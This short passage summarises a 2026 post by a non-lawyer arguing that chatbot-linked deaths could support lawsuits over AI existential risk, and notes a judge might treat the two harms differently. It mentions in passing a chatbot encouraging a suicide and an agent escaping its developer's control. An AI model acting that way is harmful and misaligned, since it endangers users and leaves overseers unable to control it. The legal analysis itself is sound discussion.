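*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a 2026 post by a non-lawyer, suggests using chatbot deaths as evidence. It argues that American law is reluctant to speculate about new dangers but readily stops people from repeating roughly the same behaviour that has already killed someone. A chatbot that encourages a suicide and an agent that escapes its developer's control both show that companies can't fully predict their models. But a judge could accept that and still decide that the two aren't roughly the same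 behaviour and need different remedies.
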